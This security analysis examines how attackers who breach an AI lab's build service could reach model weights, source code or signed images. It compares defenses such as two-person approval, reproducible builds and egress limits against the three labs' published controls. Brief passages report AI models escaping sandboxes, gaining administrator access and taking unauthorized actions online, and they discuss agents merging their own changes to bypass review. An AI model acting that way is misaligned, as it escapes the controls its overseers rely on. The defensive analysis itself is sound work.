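A hypothetical lab uses a hosted repository and a hosted build service, rents a cloud cluster and keeps its weights in cloud storage. The build service holds three credentials: a token that reads the code, a token that uploads container images, and a cloud key that deploys new versions. An attacker breaks into the build service and copies all three.

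What the attacker needs next depends on how the lab has set its permissions. In a loosely run lab, the deployment key can also read the weight storage from anywhere on the internet, and the cluster runs any image with the expected name.

A stricter lab gives the build service no access to the weights. Its storage accepts connections only from the research network, and anyone who wants to read the weights needs temporary permission from two colleagues. Two people must also approve changes to the code the lab deploys. The cluster checks each image for a signature, and data can leave only for approved destinations. Most of these controls resemble ones OpenAI has described. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its current account of how it manages risk, lists approval by several people and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights.

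| Route | Loosely run lab | Strict lab |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | No further credentials or approvals | Two credentials and one approval by two colleagues, plus a way to get the files out |
| Altered code | No further credentials or approvals, but the new program has to send the weights out | One signing key if a separate system holds it, otherwise none, plus a way to get the files out |
| Knowledge | No further credentials or approvals | None for any code the build service can read |

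**Direct route.** In the strict lab, the attacker needs one credential to enter the research network and another that can read the weights, and two colleagues must approve any new permission. But the attacker can get past all three obstacles by infecting the laptop of an engineer who is logged in to the network and whose access colleagues have already approved. RAND's requirement for independent layers addresses this problem, since two controls that fail together provide little more protection than one.

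**Altered code.** In the loosely run lab, the attacker uploads a changed image under the usual name and waits for the cluster to restart the job. The new program then reads the weights with the job's permissions. In the strict lab, where reviewers might catch a malicious change to the source code, an attacker who controls the build service can instead change the program during the build, after the reviewers have approved the source.

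The signature stops this only if the attacker can't get the altered image signed. If the build service signs the images itself, it will sign the altered one too, as LiteLLM's release process did in October 2026. The strict lab may then have no further credential or approval to stop the attacker. Its remaining protection is the limit on outgoing data, which can't block everything because a serving job has to answer users.

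**Knowledge route.** The build service needs the source code to do its work, so an attacker who breaches the service gets the code in both labs. The strict lab can reduce the loss by letting the service read fewer repositories, but the rules for the weights don't protect the code.

In the strict lab, the attack people usually worry about, using a stolen storage key, therefore takes the most additional steps. Attacking through altered code takes fewer, and copying source code takes none. A lab could have excellent rules for access to its weights and still be badly exposed if it trusts whatever its build service produces.

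### The argument over GitHub and Slack

Hacktron's founders argue that AI labs shouldn't keep such sensitive work on hosted services like GitHub and Slack, and their own break-in supports this argument. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, they went from finding the first flaw to reaching OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours. The flaw was in libheif, an image-reading library that OpenAI's public forum used. OpenAI's engineers would have seen nothing about the library to suggest that it could endanger their code.

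RAND's work gives the founders some support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted material to unauthorized people. They recommend that labs wanting to protect their insights from leading state agencies ban AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems and do the most sensitive work on networks with no internet connection. A main repository on GitHub that employees can reach through ChatGPT falls well short of that standard.

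People who favor putting separate controls around the weights first can cite the same break-in. The repository reportedly contained no weights, so copying all of it wouldn't have given the attacker the model. RAND chose to study weights partly because a lab can protect them more easily than code. Many engineers have to read and change the code, but most people who use a model never need a copy of its weights.

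Moving the code to a lab's own servers would also solve only part of the problem. The Gheist attackers succeeded against GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves, because a stolen employee token works there too. A system the lab builds itself can be less secure than a hosted one. RAND advises organizations at its lowest security level to rely on established security products because products they build themselves are more likely to introduce new flaws. A large AI lab has the staff to do better, but would have to maintain the system for years.

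OpenAI has been working on a replacement for GitHub, though not for security reasons. *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub* (Palazzolo and Holmes, 2026) reported in March that the decision followed an increase in GitHub outages. *OpenAI building GitHub alternative after frequent platform outages and disruptions* (Tom's Hardware) says some outages kept engineers from working on code together for several hours, and that the project was still months from completion. *OpenAI is building a GitHub competitor that could challenge its biggest investor* (The Decoder) adds that OpenAI was considering offering the product to other companies. If it did, OpenAI would host other companies' code and attract attackers for the same reason GitHub does now.

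A private replacement would protect OpenAI's code from a breach of GitHub itself, such as the one in May 2026. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped Hacktron, because if employees connected their coding agents to the new system, an intruder with an employee's ChatGPT account could still reach the code.

Separate controls can fail too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, reports that the company's own AI agents gained administrator access to internal systems in its research infrastructure in July 2026. OpenAI has since redesigned its network controls so that compromising one job or supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach other internal networks.

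The separate controls matter more for protecting the weights than who hosts the code, because they can stop an attacker who has already taken over the repository. Keeping the repository private doesn't protect a storage key left in a build job. Hacktron's founders have the better argument when it comes to research knowledge, since the repository is one of the main places a lab keeps it. But the lab would still gain more from limiting what each employee and connected program can read than from only changing hosts.

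### Why nobody can give an honest percentage

Three of the seven links in OpenAI's path run through developer services, but the resulting share, 43%, means very little because it depends on how the table divides the path. Listing the encryption keys separately from the weight storage would make eight links and lower the share to 38% without any change at OpenAI. The evidence also comes from different years and different parts of the company.

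An average would be the wrong measure in any case, because attackers need only one path that works. Even if only one of a lab's 100 build jobs can reach the weights, an attacker who compromises that job could steal them.

No one can calculate the probability of theft from the number of obstacles, either. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three controls. If the controls are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. If compromising one engineer's laptop gets the attacker past all three, the chance is 10%. Outsiders don't know which case is closer to the situation at any lab, and the lab itself may not know until someone tests its controls.

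RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5, but those scores can't fill the gap because they describe a single operation against an average technology company with only common defenses. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. RAND notes that the overall chance of success is higher when attackers make many attempts. For example, an attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries.

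Incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed give a firmer minimum for OpenAI's exposure. By mid-2026, the company had kept its main code repository on GitHub, run at least one job with valuable signing credentials on GitHub Actions, and let malicious npm packages reach that job and two employees' devices. These incidents show that the knowledge route at OpenAI passed through hosted developer services.

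Public evidence doesn't show whether the other two routes offer no usable access, a short path to the weights, or something in between. The direct route is closed if no credential in a lab's build services can read the weights or obtain permission to read them. The altered-code route is closed only if everything those services produce must pass a check outside their control before it can run beside the weights. A lab can test both conditions by comparing its build credentials and programs with the list of jobs that load weights, but OpenAI's published accounts don't include such a comparison.

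## What would keep a breached build service away from the weights?

A lab protects its weights best by giving its build services no permission to read them, and by having a separate system check any software those services produce before it runs on machines that hold the weights. Approval rules and limits on outgoing data can slow an attacker who gets past these defenses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they have adopted some of these controls, but none of their published accounts includes an outside test of whether a breached build service could reach the weights.

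### Credentials that work for one job

How well short-lived credentials protect a lab depends on the rule that decides which jobs can get a temporary cloud key. A narrow rule might accept only the deployment workflow on the main branch of one repository. If the rule accepts any workflow in the company's GitHub organization, an attacker who gets into the least important repository can request the same key.

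Temporary keys work well against an attacker who copies stored secrets to use elsewhere, as the CircleCI thief did, but much less well against one who still controls the build service. The service signs the statements that identify each job to the cloud provider, so an attacker who can make it sign false ones can pose as any of the lab's jobs. The lab therefore also has to limit what genuine build jobs may do. A job that compiles a program doesn't need to read the weights the program will later load. If no build job can read the weights, an attacker posing as one can't download them.

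### A separate build system for code that runs near the weights

AI labs build many programs that don't need access to the weights, such as phone apps and software libraries for customers. A lab can build these on a hosted service and build the code for its research and serving clusters on a separate system with its own accounts, package store and signing keys. Malware in a build job like the one that signed OpenAI's Mac programs would then find no credentials for the clusters.

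It also helps to have the cluster fetch approved programs from a store, because a build service that sends them to the cluster directly needs a credential that works there.

The separation fails when both systems depend on the same thing. An attacker who controls the hosted code repository can change source code that the second system later builds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one defense, which is to require signed commits in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Each engineer signs changes with a private key, so an intruder at the repository host can't forge the signatures. Signing doesn't help if the intruder controls the engineer's laptop, or if the lab also accepts changes that the host signs itself. Attackers may also reach the second system through a shared login service or an administrator who manages both systems.

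### Approval by two people

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These controls make it much less likely that one stolen account would expose the weights.

A two-person approval rule works only if an attacker can't get both people's credentials. In October 2026, LiteLLM let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from both. Requiring each engineer to touch a physical key makes this harder, because someone with only a copied token can't do that. But the key doesn't stop malware on an engineer's laptop just after a colleague has approved that engineer's request.

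Two-person approval also does little to protect against altered code, because a serving job can start without an employee asking for access. The lab has to control which program the job runs.

### Checking programs before they run

A cluster can block a program from starting unless it has a valid signature and a provenance record that names the expected repository and build process. This stops an attacker who steals the container store's password and uploads a substitute program, but not one inside a build service that signs the programs it builds. Anthropic says it has a build pipeline with signature verification, based on SLSA, but doesn't say whether its clusters reject programs that fail the check.

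A second, independent build can catch the alteration. Suppose the hosted service builds a container image from a commit, and a machine the lab controls builds the same commit. If both follow exactly the same steps, the two images should match bit for bit. A third system compares them and signs the image only if they match. An attacker would then have to make the same change in both builds.

Two builds of the same code often differ even when nobody has interfered. A program may record the time it was built, or include files in whatever order the disk lists them. Engineers have to remove all such differences before they can treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering, and the lab has to run every build twice. The comparison also can't reveal hostile code that both machines received, such as an infected npm package. Anthropic's description of its ASL-3 measures doesn't mention repeated builds,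 though repeated builds address the weakness that signatures leave open.

### How long two terabytes take to leave

Because weight files are large, a lab can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the network that holds them. At a limit of 100 megabits per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

| Outgoing speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Reduced copy (500 gigabytes) |
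|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The last column is for a thief who first shrinks the file by storing each of the model's numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16, for instance, cuts the file to a quarter of its size but makes the model work somewhat worse.

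A delay of 44 hours helps if someone is monitoring the traffic. A lab that cut off the transfer after half an hour would lose 22.5 gigabytes, about 1% of the file, which is far too little to run the model. But CircleCI's attacker had held customers' secrets for 13 days before the company warned anyone, and a lab that took that long would lose the whole file. A patient thief could also stay well below the limit. At 1 megabit per second, 1% of the allowance, the transfer might pass for ordinary traffic and would finish in about six months.

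The limit has to apply to the whole network. If ten machines are each allowed 100 megabits per second, a thief who controls all ten needs only 4.4 hours to copy the weights. The limit must also cover copies that a cloud provider can make between customers' accounts, since these may never pass through the lab's network equipment.

The lowest limit a lab can set depends on what the cluster does. A model that writes 100 words a second sends roughly 5 kilobits a second, so 100 megabits a second is enough for about 20,000 answers at once. A research cluster with a few hundred users could manage with far less. A public service with millions of users needs more, and hostile code in a serving job could hide pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to an accomplice. The lab also has to make exceptions to move its own weights between data centers, and an attacker may try to use those exceptions.

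Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" in 2025 and didn't publish the speeds. It said that setting them had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting intruders. It expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being detected, and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

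Network barriers can also fail because they are misconfigured. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a mistake in an outside company's test environment let Claude models reach the internet. A hostile program might have used the same gaps.

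### Running one's own build machines

A lab can run jobs from a service such as GitHub Actions on its own machines, called self-hosted runners. The lab then controls the machines' software and network connections. But GitHub still sends them jobs, so an attacker who takes over the lab's GitHub organization can send them jobs too. If a runner is inside the research network, the attacker's jobs run on a machine close to the weights.

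Research on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and training AI models, shows how easily such machines can be compromised. In January 2024, John Stawinski of the security company Praetorian described how researchers had broken into the project's self-hosted runners. They first became contributors by correcting a typo (Willison, 2024, *14th January 2024*). PyTorch's settings then let jobs from their later proposals run without approval. According to SecurityWeek, a runner installed with the default steps stays in use after a job ends, so an intruder can keep access to it.

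According to Stawinski's account, reproduced by the newsletter PyCoder's Weekly, the researchers found that PyTorch's workflows used an Amazon key for uploading files and GitHub tokens belonging to the project's bots. Praetorian says the attack would have let the researchers change PyTorch's main code directly and publish malicious releases. This is a particular danger for AI labs because a program that trains a model with PyTorch has the weights in memory, so a malicious release could reach the weights without anyone breaking into the lab's own build service.

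GitHub had made a similar mistake. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes a misconfigured self-hosted runner that gave access to GitHub's internal infrastructure. Khan thought an attacker could very likely have used that access to put malicious code into the images GitHub uses to create its hosted runners, and so reach every customer that used those runners. GitHub paid a $20,000 reward for the report.

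The PyTorch researchers recommended requiring approval for all outside collaborators, not only first-time contributors. A stranger can't submit a typo fix to a lab's private repositories, but someone with an employee's stolen token could still get in, so the lab should also replace each runner after one job and keep the machines on a network that can't reach the weights. With those precautions, the lab's own machines are a good place to run the second build in a comparison, because a breach of the hosted service wouldn't affect them unless they get their instructions from it.

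### What the labs say they have adopted

| Lab | Access to weights | Code and builds | Outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Physical key and a second person's approval, for a limited time | Signed commits, extra reviews, signature verification | "Preliminary" speed limits |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs | Better-protected build credentials, minimum package age and provenance checks, which OpenAI was still introducing in May | Restricted by default where models run |
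| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Level 3 may include measures that prevent anyone from getting access alone | No specific build controls | Level 3 may include measures against copying data out |

Anthropic is the most specific of the three and also states what its measures don't cover. ASL-3 excludes state hacking programs that target the company specifically, and insiders who already have or can request access to the systems that process weights. In 2025 the company was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Anthropic says that allowing only approved programs to run on employees' computers blocks less sophisticated malware. But an approved program such as Node, which runs JavaScript, can still run a malicious npm package.

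Copies held by other companies need the same protection. Anthropic says partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval for access.

Most of the measures OpenAI has introduced since the Hugging Face break-in are meant to contain its own AI models. EconoTimes reports that the company trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape from their isolated environments. OpenAI doesn't claim the environments are impossible to breach. Similar barriers could hinder malicious code from a build service, but only if they also cover the serving and training programs.

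The potential harm from stolen weights has also grown. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave Astra the company's first "Critical" cybersecurity rating. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

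Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends "Level 2+", which is RAND's second level with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends Level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development, and Level 4 for those that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

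These numbers refer to RAND's goals, and Google DeepMind says it isn't adopting the concrete measures RAND lists for each level. A Level 4 model at Google therefore might not meet RAND's software requirements. The framework also lets the company accept weaker security if that security matches or exceeds what protects similar models elsewhere. One lab's poor security could then be used to justify another's, though Google DeepMind says its protections may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

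METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Meta, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Having a policy doesn't show that a company has separated its build services from its weights.

### Who has checked

Anthropic and OpenAI both report SOC 2 Type 2 audits, in which an outside accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Both have ISO 27001 certificates for their security management. These checks are useful evidence that controls exist and employees follow them. But a company helps decide what a SOC 2 audit covers, and it can pass one without anyone having tried to get from a build job to the weights.

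Outsiders have also audited Anthropic's initial design for ASL-3. Anthropic said the audits produced "important suggestions" for improvement but didn't say what they were. It also planned for METR to independently review the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions online. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to help test OpenAI's defenses. Such a test could include an attack through the build service, but there was no promise in the announcement to publish results.

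Google DeepMind says that Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, but its framework doesn't say whether outsiders carry them out. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with "limited external accountability."

For a much more direct test, a lab could give outsiders control of an ordinary build job and ask them to reach a harmless file that is stored and protected like the weights. The lab could then publish whether they succeeded and how long it took to notice them, without revealing how its network is arranged.

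### What the controls cost

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how much such protections can disrupt research. In August 2026, it said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring the models also took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used, though this varied widely. These figures come mainly from containing AI models, so they don't show what securing a build service would take. But containing models and securing a build service both require engineers to cut connections that other teams depend on.

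Anthropic, by contrast, said its new code review rules hadn't significantly slowed its engineers. The two accounts are compatible, because requiring another person to approve a change is much less disruptive than rebuilding a network. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees were working on security and related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

Google DeepMind says that for models that could assist cyberattacks, higher security levels would probably not justify their "costs to innovation", partly because defenders can use AI too. It also argues that strict security at one company does little for society unless the whole field adopts it. That argument is weak against easy controls, such as removing a build job's access to the weights, because they protect the company whatever its competitors do. It is stronger against the most burdensome controls. According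 to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic has also said that it may be unable to meet higher security standards alone.

### When AI agents write and merge the code

AI agents can propose far more code than people can carefully read. If a lab's agents propose 500 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 125 hours, a full day's work for about 16 people. Fewer reviewers would have to skim some changes or leave them unread.

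Anthropic has had Claude help review routine changes since at least 2025, especially in less sensitive files and for minor updates to work that people have already approved. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention, but an AI's review isn't equivalent to a second person's. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same flaw both times. An attacker who learns how to word a malicious change so that the model accepts it can also reuse that wording.

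Agents also make it unclear who counts as the second person. If an engineer tells an agent to write a change and then approves it, only one human is involved, even though the records show two accounts. An attacker with that engineer's login could do both steps. The lab can prevent this by treating an agent's work as the work of whoever started the agent, and requiring approval from somebody else.

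The agents themselves may also behave badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and code review among the barriers against harmful actions by the company's own models. An agent that can merge its own changes can bypass that review, whether it is following an attacker's hidden instructions or acting on its own. Agents that work on code for the weight systems should therefore have no permission to merge or approve that code, or to change the approval rules.

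A lab can reserve human review for the code that runs beside the weights and let AI review much of the rest. But it is hard to decide which changes need human review. Changes to build scripts and package lists look routine, yet a one-line version update can bring in thousands of lines of code that no one at the lab has read.
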